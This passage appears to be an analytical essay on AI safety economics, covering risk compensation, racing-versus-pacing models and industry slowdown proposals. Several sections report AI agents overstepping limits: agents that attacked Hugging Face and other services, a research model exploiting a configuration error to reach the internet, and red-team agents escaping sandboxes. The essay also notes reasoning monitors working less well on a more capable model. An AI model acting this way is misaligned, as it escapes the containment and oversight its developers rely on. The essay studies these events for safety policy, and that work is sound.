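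Observing how the same company behaves as competition changes would be more informative, for example whether it shortens its testing after a rival's release. OpenAI came close to admitting that rivals matter when it adopted its 2025 rule about following a rival's release of a critical-risk model. But in 2026 it accepted losing time to its competitors when it paused some training and delayed parts of Astra's development. A model in which every developer cuts safety to the minimum would not predict that. However, the training pause came only after the Hugging Face attack, so it is weak evidence of how a developer would respond to a danger that had not yet embarrassed it.

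## Why a safety advance can leave risk unchanged

A government could make up for developers' underinvestment in safety by paying for a better safety method and giving it to all of them. This would raise the danger threshold, but a developer that had been holding back because of the risk could then build a more capable system. Taking more risk because an activity has become safer is called risk compensation. It differs from crowding out, where outside help leads a developer to cut its own safety spending. Even a developer with no safety spending to cut can compensate by raising capability.

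### A worked example

Suppose a developer chooses capability c, and disaster is certain at capability s. The probability of disaster is c/s, so a better safety method means a higher s. The developer earns c if all goes well and nothing if there is a disaster, which gives it an expected payoff of

c(1 − c/s).

The developer's expected payoff is highest when c = s/2, so the risk is always 50%. If s is 10, the developer builds a system of capability 5 and expects to earn 2.5. If a safety advance raises s to 20, the developer builds one of capability 10 and expects to earn 5. The advance doubles the danger threshold for any given tolerance, and would have cut the risk to 25% if the developer had stayed at capability 5. But the developer doubles capability as well, which keeps the risk at 50%.

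The advance halves the risk that comes with each unit of capability, which works like a price cut. *Notes on risk compensation*, a forum post that analyses a similar model, compares this to better farming that makes carrots cheaper. A shopper may then buy more carrots but the same number of potatoes. Carrots correspond to capability and potatoes to survival. The 50% figure depends on the formula for risk, but other formulas can also leave risk unchanged after an advance. If risk were c²/s, for example, the developer would choose a risk of one third whatever the value of s.

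The result changes if capability has a limit. If c cannot exceed 6, the developer still chooses 5 when s is 10, but can only go up to 6 when s is 20. The same advance then cuts the risk from 50% to 30%.

Suppose a disaster would also do harm H = 8 to people outside the company, and whoever chooses c, perhaps a regulator, takes this into account. The payoff becomes c(1 − c/s) − H·c/s, and the best choice is c = (s − H)/2. As s goes from 10 to 20, capability goes from 1 to 6 and the risk rises from 10% to 30%. But total welfare, the expected earnings minus the expected harm to outsiders, also rises, from 0.1 to 1.8, because at s = 10 the technology was so dangerous that it was hardly worth using.

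| | s = 10 | s = 20 | s = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on capability | c = 5, risk 50% | c = 10, risk 50% | c = 20, risk 50% |
| Capability limited to 6 | c = 5, risk 50% | c = 6, risk 30% | c = 6, risk 15% |
| Outside harm counted, no limit | c = 1, risk 10% | c = 6, risk 30% | c = 16, risk 40% |
| Outside harm counted, limit of 6 | c = 1, risk 10% | c = 6, risk 30% | c = 6, risk 15% |

Higher risk after a safety advance is therefore not bad in itself. If planes still crashed as often per flight as the Wright brothers' prototypes, almost nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes in total. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work made each flight much safer, because passengers gain little from reckless flying. In the bottom row of the table, risk also rises first and then falls.

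Who bears the harm matters more. In the example, the outsiders' expected loss rises from 0.8 to 2.4, so they are worse off unless they share in the gains. The total improves because the person choosing c weighed the outsiders' losses against the benefits. Suppose instead that the 8 is the company's own loss, and that outsiders would lose a further 20, which the company ignores. The company makes the same choices and gains 1.7 from the advance. But the outsiders' expected loss rises by 4, from 2 to 6, so the advance does more harm than good.

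### The safety-performance tradeoff

Developers also have to consider what their rivals will do with a safety advance. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents an interactive model that adds this competition. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the tool with Trager, explains the model with a curve that shows the highest performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A company that accepts more risk moves along the curve to a more capable system, much as an investor accepts more risk for a higher return.

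A safety breakthrough shifts the curve, so that a system with the same performance is safer than before. A company could keep the whole safety gain by leaving performance unchanged. But if its rivals use the breakthrough to improve their performance, it will fall behind unless it does the same. Modeling Cooperation explains that this competition can erase the safety gain.

Companies can't compensate in this way once they reach the performance boundary, where any further gain in performance is prohibitively expensive. In the worked example, the boundary is the performance limit of 6. An advance that raises s from 10 to 12 leads the developer to increase performance from 5 to 6, which leaves the risk at 50%. Raising s above 12 lowers the risk. Small safety improvements may therefore not reduce risk until companies reach the boundary.

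Oddly, this implies that safety research may help most when companies care little about safety. Careless companies are already at the boundary and have no room to compensate, whereas moderately careful ones do. The model leaves out the possibility that better safety encourages research that pushes the boundary outwards. Careless companies would then compensate too, though probably less.

A breakthrough can even raise total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. In the model, it happens only if the improvement works at all levels of performance and a particular mathematical rule decides who wins the race. In the worked example with outside harm, total risk rises even without a race, but the example also assumes that the advance halves the risk at every capability.

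Suppose a new safeguard halves the risk, but only for systems up to capability 5. With s at 10 and no outside harm, the developer stays at 5 because a more capable system would lose the protection, and the risk falls from 50% to 25%. Some real safeguards probably work this way. For instance, monitoring of written reasoning generally worked less well on Astra than on its less capable predecessor.

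### When two states race

A safety advance can more easily raise net risk when a small change in safety is enough to make someone deploy instead of waiting. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to use a risky technology such as an AI weapon. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up in every period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better, if it has one. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. At level 3 the technology is completely safe.

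If there is no disaster, the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is the enmity between the two states. If either state causes a disaster, both get −1. Since e is less than 1, even bitter enemies would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has a disaster risk above about 20% each time a state deploys it, both states can hold back, and they use a weaker version if the laggard catches up. If that risk is below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. Under the model's formulas, the race has about a 4% chance of ending in disaster when the risk per deployment is 22% and both states hold back. If safety research reduces the risk per deployment to 15%, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises to about 16%. Even if research reduces the risk per deployment to 5%, that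 chance is about 5%, slightly higher than when both states held back.

Once both states deploy their most powerful versions at every stage, any further safety improvement lowers the overall risk. Hostile states reach this point while the technology is still quite dangerous, so safety advances are more likely to help them than friendlier rivals. But in the model, greater hostility never lowers the overall risk and often raises it.

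The sudden jumps in risk arise partly because the model allows only three knowledge levels, and real states might adjust more gradually. Stafford and colleagues found the same pattern with more than two racers, with disasters that harm only the state responsible, and without a completely safe final level. They looked only at the equilibrium with the lowest risk, so real rivals might face a higher risk. In their example, major powers have held back from using fully autonomous weapons for fear of terrible mistakes, and a partial safety advance might persuade them to go ahead while the remaining risk is large.

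### The dangerous valley

A company that has already trained a model faces a similar decision about whether to release it. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) argues that better alignment can push a system into a "dangerous valley". A badly aligned system is so risky that even a selfish developer won't deploy it, while a very well-aligned one is safe enough for everyone. In between, a system can be safe enough for the developer to profit from but still too dangerous for society, because the developer doesn't bear all the harm.

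For example, suppose a system would earn its developer 10 if all goes well, but a catastrophe would cost the developer 40 and everyone else 450. The developer deploys if the probability of catastrophe is below 20%, but society would want it to wait until the probability is below 2%. An alignment advance that lowers the probability from 25% to 15% leads the developer to deploy, with an expected gain of 2.5 for itself and an expected loss of 67.5 for everyone else. Without the advance, the developer would not have deployed, and everyone else would have avoided that loss. A further advance that lowers the probability to 1% would make the combined expected value of deployment positive.

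Guest and colleagues point out that the same problem applies to regulators and others who influence a release, and to decisions about whether to start or continue training. A developer can also enter the valley by mistake. Guest and colleagues discuss this separately, as a false sense of security, and tentatively expect it to do more harm than the valley. Suppose that in the worked example an advance raises s from 10 to 12, but the developer believes s has reached 20. The developer builds a system of capability 10, expecting a risk of 50%, but the real risk is 83%.

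Guest and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also called Sydney, which was blatantly misaligned. Microsoft could apparently have improved its behaviour with existing techniques, but they suggest that the company's failure to do so may have been good for the world. The chatbot made more people aware of alignment problems without doing much harm, whereas a fix that wouldn't necessarily work on more capable systems might have reassured them too soon. This is speculative, as we don't know what people would have believed if Microsoft had fixed the chatbot. Guest and colleagues still want public institutions to support alignment work, and they think careful choices can make it highly beneficial.

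### Seat belts, racing drivers and chatbots

These models show that compensation can cancel a safety gain, but not that it usually does. The best-known evidence comes from road safety. According to *Notes on risk compensation*, Peltzman reported in 1975 that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Many later studies, including some follow-ups to Peltzman's, found little or no compensation. Modeling Cooperation likewise says that riskier behaviour reduces the benefit of seat belts and bicycle helmets without eliminating it.

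A study that looks only at the first few years after a safety measure might underestimate how much people compensate for it, because they may take a long time to respond. Drivers need to notice that their cars have become safer before they change their habits, and speed limits take even longer to change. The delay is also a benefit, because accidents are less likely until behaviour adjusts.

The best evidence for strong compensation seems to come from NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, as the worked example would predict. A commuter who drives recklessly may save only a few minutes, but a racing driver who goes slightly faster can win. Frontier developers are more like racing drivers, since a small lead can be very valuable. They also bear less of the potential harm than a driver does in a crash, and they can take new safeguards into account in their next release. Compensation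 is therefore probably stronger in AI than on ordinary roads, though we can't tell from racing alone whether it would cancel the whole gain.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the seat-belt argument to AI, warning that safety features can lead operators to take more risks. It argues that engineers can judge a system's safety only in the context of its use. By this standard, a test that holds the model and its use fixed measures how far the threshold has risen, but gives little information about how much safer people will be.

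Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may have led to risk compensation in AI. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that RLHF may have made some companies comfortable releasing models that were more capable, and so perhaps more dangerous, than those they would otherwise have released. This differs from the claim that RLHF made models more capable.

The development of GPT-4 supports part of this claim. OpenAI used RLHF first to make the model helpful and later to make it harmless. When a tester pretended to be an anti-AI radical, the early version suggested assassinating leaders in the AI field and named them. Guest and colleagues note that nobody suggests OpenAI intended to release that version. Without the second round of training, OpenAI would probably have released GPT-4 later or in a more limited form. But this doesn't show that RLHF raised the total risk, because OpenAI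 or a rival might have released a less capable model with worse safeguards instead.

### Can safety research do harm?

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who works on AI safeguards and governance, thinks that better alignment could lead companies to build and deploy so many powerful systems that the total risk rises. In a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, he based this argument on the Jevons paradox, which is that more efficient steam engines can increase total coal use because people run them more when they are cheaper to run.

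He said he would probably press a button to stop research on automated alignment, superalignment (aligning systems smarter than people) and scalable oversight (helping people supervise such systems). He would still allow work, including his own, that removes dangerous abilities from models. That exception fits the worked example, where a limit on capability prevents compensation. He also worries that alignment research gives companies a respectable reason to move fast and does little about people who misuse AI or ignore good practice.

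Total risk rises in the way Casper describes only if the growth in deployment more than offsets the improvement in safety. If an advance halves the risk from each system, for example, companies would have to deploy more than twice as many systems. Casper finds it plausible that AI is in this situation, but he argues from incentives and doesn't estimate how strongly companies respond. Shapira's main objection was tactical. He already tells people that alignment teams aren't doing enough, and he doesn't want to add that their work is harmful. That may be a good reason to keep the argument out of a campaign, but it doesn't show that Casper is wrong.

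Safety research could also backfire if only some developers use it. If new safeguards are voluntary and slow development down, careful companies may adopt them and fall behind careless ones. The careless companies can then attract more investment and use their better models to speed up their own research. This risk comes mainly from research that gives careful developers more to do. Research that makes existing safeguards less burdensome has the opposite effect, because careful developers give up less by using them.

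A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* replies to Casper more directly, arguing that compensation requires "meaningful restraint" and that developers are not currently holding back much. If they are already going as fast as they can, a safety advance simply makes them safer. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also found little restraint in a laboratory race. Participants often chose the faster, unsafe option in every treatment, including the one where their private risk could reach 90%.

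The post agreed that there was little restraint yet, but said this had a good chance of changing. It may have started to change in 2026, when OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release until its leaders judged the safeguards sufficient. If those safeguards had been ready earlier, Astra might have been released earlier. Casper's argument therefore becomes more relevant as developers become more cautious.

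The commenter also thought that much technical safety work helps people agree on how large the risks are. This matters because the developer that underestimates the danger most is likely to be the one that presses ahead. Research that reveals a danger can make such a developer more careful, even if it doesn't make any system safer by itself.

People also disagree about what to do while the answer is uncertain. *When is AI safety research harmful* argues for continuing safety research, on the grounds that stopping a research programme is much easier than starting one. A reader replied that the opposite is often true, because people who earn their living from a programme will resist closing it, especially if outsiders find it hard to evaluate. This is a fair concern about institutions but a weak reason to stop now, because many systems are already in use and better safeguards for them reduce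 risk immediately, whatever developers build next.

### Which safety work, and for whom?

A large safety gain can reduce risk when a small one would not, by carrying a system across the dangerous valley or bringing developers to the performance boundary. But if nothing limits capability, even a large gain can leave the risk unchanged or raise it, as in the worked example. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share their results until they can reduce the risk substantially. This is hard to do because most research advances in small steps and nobody knows exactly where the valley ends. Waiting also withholds protection from anyone who has already deployed the technology, and prevents other researchers from checking the work or building on it.

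Researchers can also choose work that makes moderately capable systems much safer without doing the same for the most dangerous ones. Stafford and colleagues think this could encourage states to use a less powerful version of a weapon instead of a riskier one. *Notes on risk compensation* gives similar advice, but acknowledges that work on more advanced systems may be less likely to displace other people's safety work.

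Who should receive safety knowledge depends on how each recipient would behave without it. Stafford and colleagues' results support sharing it with a rival that would deploy its most powerful technology anyway, and being more careful about sharing it with one that is holding back. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest sharing with the leader when the losers of a race can also cause a disaster, because the leader may otherwise leave too much of the safety work to others. These recommendations conflict if the leader is holding back only because of the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

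Governments could instead limit how much risk developers may take, so that developers can't offset a safety gain by deploying more dangerous systems. Guest and colleagues propose licences that would let a regulator block a deployment that is too dangerous for society, even if it would be profitable. They also want strong security for model weights, which would leave fewer groups able to deploy dangerous systems.

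The effect of safety rules also depends on which companies they cover. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Weak safety standards for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than it would be without regulation. Suitable standards for both companies commit each to a level of safety, and can improve safety and performance.

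Regulators and developers will still misjudge some systems, so Guest and colleagues recommend keeping the ability to change or withdraw a system after release, for example by letting customers use it only through the developer's servers.

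## Racing and slowing down when the threshold rises over time

The models of risk compensation compare a developer's choices before and after a single safety advance. In practice, safety knowledge builds up month by month, so developers also choose when to take each step. A system that would be too dangerous this year might be safe enough in two years. A developer can race, which means developing capability at full speed, or pace, which means slowing down so that safety can keep up. A developer that paces can keep building as the danger threshold rises.

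### What a delay gains and costs

Delay carries its own risks, because dangerous systems may already be in use. State risk is the danger of having a system of a given capability, and it accumulates for as long as the system exists. For example, criminals might learn to misuse a model that anyone can buy. Step risk is the danger of building the next system, whose properties nobody knows yet, such as the chance that a new model breaks out of its sandbox during training.

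Suppose existing systems carry a hazard rate of h per month, and building the next system adds a one-off hazard of K. Safety learning shrinks both at a rate of σ per month. Suppose also that the danger ends once the next system is running safely, perhaps because it can help to align its successors. Waiting L months then removes K(1 − e^(−σL)) of step risk and adds h(1 − e^(−σL))/σ of state risk. The wait lowers the total risk if

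h < σK.

This condition doesn't contain L, so a long wait helps whenever a short one does. If K is 10% and σ is 8.6% a month, waiting helps when the hazard from existing systems is below 0.86% a month. Without safety learning, σ is zero and waiting only prolongs exposure to that hazard. But if the next system would stay dangerous after its release, waiting looks better than under the formula, because each month of delay is also a month without that system.

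### Two firms and a rising threshold

In their September 2026 paper, Fudenberg and Koh ask whether two profit-seeking firms would ever slow down without a government making them. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Its capability is the total of its past speeds, so a pause leaves capability unchanged. The danger threshold rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The gap between the capability frontier and the threshold therefore grows at rate 1 − g if the leading firm races, stays the same if it moves at speed g, and shrinks at rate g if both firms pause.

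Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability A earns profits at the rate

e^(αA − βB),

where B is its rival's capability and α > β > 0. A firm's own progress at full speed makes its profits grow at rate α, and its rival's makes them shrink at rate β. If both race, each firm's profits grow at α − β. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently. Neither firm counts the harm to anyone else, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if they did. All the risk in this model is state risk, because it depends only on the gap.

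The analysis concentrates on two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, tied firms race up to the threshold and then rise with it at speed g. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader may slow down to let it.

In the simplest case, the hazard is a constant λ whenever the frontier is above the threshold, by however much. Take two tied firms exactly on the threshold. If they pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they face no risk. If they race, their profits grow at α − β but they face the hazard λ. The extra growth is worth more than the risk when

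λ < (1 − g)(α − β).

Pacing can't last in that case, because either firm could switch to racing forever and do at least as well as if both raced, whatever its rival did.

A second cutoff determines whether a firm would slow down alone. Suppose a leader on the threshold faces a rival that will always race. By slowing to speed g for a while, the leader avoids the hazard but gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth. It gets nothing back through β, because the rival doesn't slow down in return. Slowing therefore pays only when

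λ > (1 − g)α,

and above this cutoff, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. For example, let α be 2, β be 1 and the hazard be 0.3:

| Speed of the threshold, g | Lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β) | Upper cutoff, (1 − g)α | Equilibrium at a hazard of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Only racing |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Racing and pacing |
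| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Only pacing |

At g = 0.5, the firms race even though this makes an eventual disaster certain, after 3.3 units of time on average. At g = 0.8, both would rather pace, but neither can bring that about alone. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the problem using an example in which the hazard grows with the gap. A firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival never stops racing. The leader gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. Slowing down lowers its payoff by only 1.5%, but a firm that expects its rival to race still has no reason to do it.

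The table assumes that firms look only at current capabilities and the current threshold. If they can also react to past behaviour, they can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either firm stops pacing. At g = 0.5, even this threat fails, because the firms prefer racing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that racing is then the only possible outcome under any strategy, but their proof also requires firms to discount the future heavily, at a rate above 4.7 in this example. Firms with long memories may still cooperate unsafely. When both equilibria exist and firms are patient enough, some arrangements in which they take turns at risky development earn both of them more than pacing does.

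Faster safety progress favours pacing because a firm that keeps to the threshold then gives up less growth. A lower hazard has the opposite effect. If researchers cut the hazard from 0.3 to 0.15 at g = 0.8, pacing would stop being an equilibrium. A safety advance can therefore encourage pacing if it makes the threshold rise faster, or undermine it if it makes being above the threshold less dangerous.

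Faster safety progress may not stop firms from racing. If the hazard is proportional to the gap, racing can remain an equilibrium even when the threshold rises almost at full speed, because racing firms then pull away from it slowly, and the danger takes a long time to build up. Firms already far above the threshold may also refuse to wait for it. At g = 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, which Fudenberg and Koh use in several examples, tied firms pause only if the threshold will catch up within about 0.08 units of time. At a discount rate of 1.1, they would wait about 0.63. An agreement to pace may therefore have to come while the frontier is still close to the threshold.

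Pacing is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal systems, because a firm that secretly races builds a lead before its rival finds out.

### Gan's takeoff model

Gan, in the November 2026 paper that separates the effect of competition from the effect of ignoring harm to others, attaches months and probabilities to a race of this kind. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability F rises from 0 to 1 over the period. The hazard rate per month is

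λ = [h(F) + k(F)·Ḟ]·e^(−S),

where Ḟ is the speed at which capability grows and S is safety knowledge. The first term in the brackets is state risk and the second is step risk. A developer that moves at half the speed faces half the step risk per month, but for twice as many months. Slowing down therefore reduces total step risk only because safety knowledge has more time to build up before each step. Gan assumes that S grows by 0.086 a month, so a year of safety research cuts the hazard at any later capability to about 36% of what it would have been.

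Several inputs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which three companies compete. At full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. A strict system of safety approval would lower the risk to 40%, which Gan treats as the effect of a 12-month pause. The other main inputs are Gan's own assumptions. Compute doubles every six months. A racing developer puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and the rest into serving customers. At full speed, state risk and step risk each make up half of the total risk. Three quarters of the total risk falls in the second half of the capability scale, which takes the last three months of an 18-month race.

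Each developer picks a constant share of compute for capability research. A developer that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a prize worth half the industry's value, but a catastrophe caused by any developer wipes out everyone's stake. Under a common rule, all developers instead use the same share, which is chosen to maximise their joint payoff.

| Situation | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
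|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The 18 months in the first row is an assumption. Gan adjusts how much the prize depends on speed until three developers choose to spend 50% of their compute on capability research. The 69 months under a common rule is a result of the model. Research can still continue at a share of 0.06% because compute doubles every six months, so developers would have almost 3,000 times as much of it by the end. This growth is also why halving the research share from 50% to 25% delays the end of the takeoff period only from 18 to 22.1 months.

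Gan explains the gap between 18 and 69 months by asking how much an extra month of delay must reduce the hazard before a developer accepts it. Under the common rule, the required reduction is 0.25% a month, which is the discount rate. For a racing developer, it is 8.3%. Of the difference, 0.5 percentage points come from the externality, because each of the three developers counts only a third of the hazard it adds. The other 7.5 points come from the contest, because a month's delay lowers the developer's chance of winning the prize. Racing developers settle on 50% because an extra month at that point reduces the hazard by just over 8%. The added safety knowledge removes 10.8%, and the longer exposure adds back 2.6%.

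Gan attributes the extra catastrophe risk to two causes, the contest for the prize and developers ignoring part of the hazard from their own research, but the share due to each depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the common rule's level. If developers instead count all the hazard from their own research but still compete, the risk falls to 33%, and the contest accounts for only the remaining 39% of the difference. The average of 91% and 39% is the 65% in the paper's headline range. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the harm it does will take three times as much risk for any given reward, including the reward for winning.

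### More safety research without a speed limit

Gan also tests requiring every developer to put 25% of its compute into safety research instead of 5%. Racing developers respond by raising capability research to 75%, which leaves no compute for customers. This partial risk compensation means the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75.0% to 53.6%, whereas it is 4.1% under a common rule with the same safety share. Risk compensation is also partial when safety research becomes 25% more productive. The risk would fall from 75% to 63% if nobody sped up, but developers race faster, which cancels about a quarter of the gain and leaves the risk at 66%.

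One developer slowing down alone doesn't reduce the risk much either. If it cuts its capability research to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three.

More surprisingly, complete openness would work as well as the common rule. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each developer's research would add to a danger that it shared in full. This result assumes that no findings stay private or come out late. It also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings too, so it is not a good argument for releasing today's models.

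### Where the numbers break down

All of these figures are illustrative calibrations. Gan says plainly that they describe a scenario and do not estimate the real risk. In four cases, no strength of competition makes developers choose the assumed 50% research share:

- The takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months.
- The chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%.
- A 12-month pause would leave the risk above about 49%.
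- State risk makes up more than about 79% of the hazard at full speed.

A short takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so each extra month of exposure is more dangerous. With a nine-month takeoff, exposure adds 6.4% for each month of delay instead of 2.6%, while the benefit from safety knowledge hardly changes. Developers still race in this case, and if the contest stays as strong as in the main scenario, they race harder, putting 95% of compute into capability research.

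The 11.8% limit is more awkward for the conclusion about competition. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophic risk are 5% to 10%. At 10%, discounting and the externality are enough to push developers past the 50% share, so the contest isn't needed to explain their speed. Gan argues that the model's probability should be higher because it assumes a full-speed takeoff, while the survey estimates allow for slower ones. That is reasonable, but the conclusion then depends heavily on how dangerous one thinks a race would be. When Gan lowers the full-speed risk from 75% to 25%, the contest's average share falls from 65% to 44%.

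In Gan's model, developers choose one research share and stick to it, so they can't respond when a rival speeds up. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model respond continuously, but nobody has measured α, β or g for real AI companies. Joint restraint is more effective than restraint by one firm in both models, which is reassuring because they rest on different assumptions. I would put much less weight on any particular number of months.

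### If firms could choose how fast safety advances

Firms don't choose how quickly the threshold rises in either model, because Fudenberg and Koh fix g and Gan fixes the safety share. What follows is inferred from their formulas, and neither paper tests it.

In Fudenberg and Koh's constant-hazard case, two firms that race forever from the threshold each get a payoff of 1/(r − α + β + λ), where r is the discount rate. This payoff doesn't depend on g, so racing firms gain nothing if safety advances slightly faster. If both firms pace instead, each gets 1/(r − g(α − β)), which rises with g because the threshold limits how fast they can safely grow. With r = 3 and the other values from the table, raising g from 0.8 to 0.9 increases each pacing firm's payoff by 4.8%.

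An industry could therefore get stuck racing, because slow safety progress makes racing the only equilibrium and racing firms have no reason to speed safety up. This is less of a problem if the hazard grows with the gap, since racing firms would then benefit somewhat from a higher threshold. Pacing firms can also do safety work more easily. A firm that builds at speed g when it could build at full speed has researchers and computers to spare, whereas a racing firm would have to slow down to free them. If pacing leads to more safety work, models with a fixed g understate its benefits.

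Other effects point the opposite way. Both firms gain from a higher threshold no matter which one pays for the safety work, so each would still be tempted to free ride on the other's spending. A firm whose permitted speed depends on safety progress would also have a reason to exaggerate that progress. And if safety researchers need advanced models to study or to work with, pausing too early could slow the threshold's rise.

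### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the agents had also hacked four other services. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), smaller training runs then resumed while the largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August.

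The second pause began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its frontier models 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet, though OpenAI says it found no easy way for them to do so undetected by its monitors. OpenAI patched the flaws and now bars internet access during training, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.

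Since the July attack, OpenAI has also been reviewing its models' activities more broadly. It has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Tribune.

Pausing training temporarily avoids step risk, and pausing internal use also reduces state risk. But the pauses were short, and OpenAI made them alone. In Gan's scenario, an 11-day delay by one of three developers would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 74.7%. That calculation counts only the extra time for general safety research. OpenAI spent its 11 days finding and closing specific holes in its containment, which probably achieved more than 11 ordinary days would have. We can't tell from the pauses which of Fudenberg and Koh's regimes the industry is in, because even a firm determined to race would stop to repair a fault that might ruin it. The pauses were still a burden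 for OpenAI, which said in August that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

### Proposals to slow down together

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

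His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

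Amodei thinks calls for a slowdown in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He believes "an extra year or two" now could greatly reduce the risk. In the terms used above, he thinks σ was close to zero in 2023 and has since become large. Gan's scenario is less encouraging about such a delay, since the best common rule with at most 12 months' delay still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe. But that result starts from a 75% risk and assumes, contrary to Amodei, that safety research gets no more productive as models improve.

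The evaluators could matter even before anyone agrees on a speed limit, since Fudenberg and Koh suggest that they would shorten the time a firm can race in secret. In the example with g = 0.8 and a discount rate of 3, pacing lasts only if each firm learns of a breach within about 0.31 units of time. Elon Musk also supported Amodei but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This would make it harder for rivals to see one another's progress. It would also leave much of the danger in place, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an internal test. Fudenberg and Koh miss this problem in their version with hidden capabilities, where they assume that a system creates no risk until its release.

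On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They promised four layers of oversight: internal controls on their models, a team to check that those controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, because each developer would gain just as much from going faster. Better audits could still lower the risk by improving safety work, though Gan's test with a 25% safety share suggests that developers would offset some of the improvement.

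Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that auditors could also help sustain pacing if rivals learned the auditors' findings. However, the accord doesn't require companies to publish them.

In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself without people), and pacing. He argues that developers' choices change the probability of disaster, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. This is also the case for a movable threshold. He still opposes a complete stop, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

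Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that careful work can reduce the risks but doubts that it can make them small enough. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's example will start a "race to the top" on safety. Mowshowitz replies that a company which stays at the frontier to set this example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. Gan's model supports part of this worry, since adding a developer makes the others go faster in the main scenario. But the model leaves out the influence Amodei claims for good practices, for example through recruits who choose an employer for its safety record, so it can't be used to tell which effect is larger.

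### Would slowing down protect incumbents?

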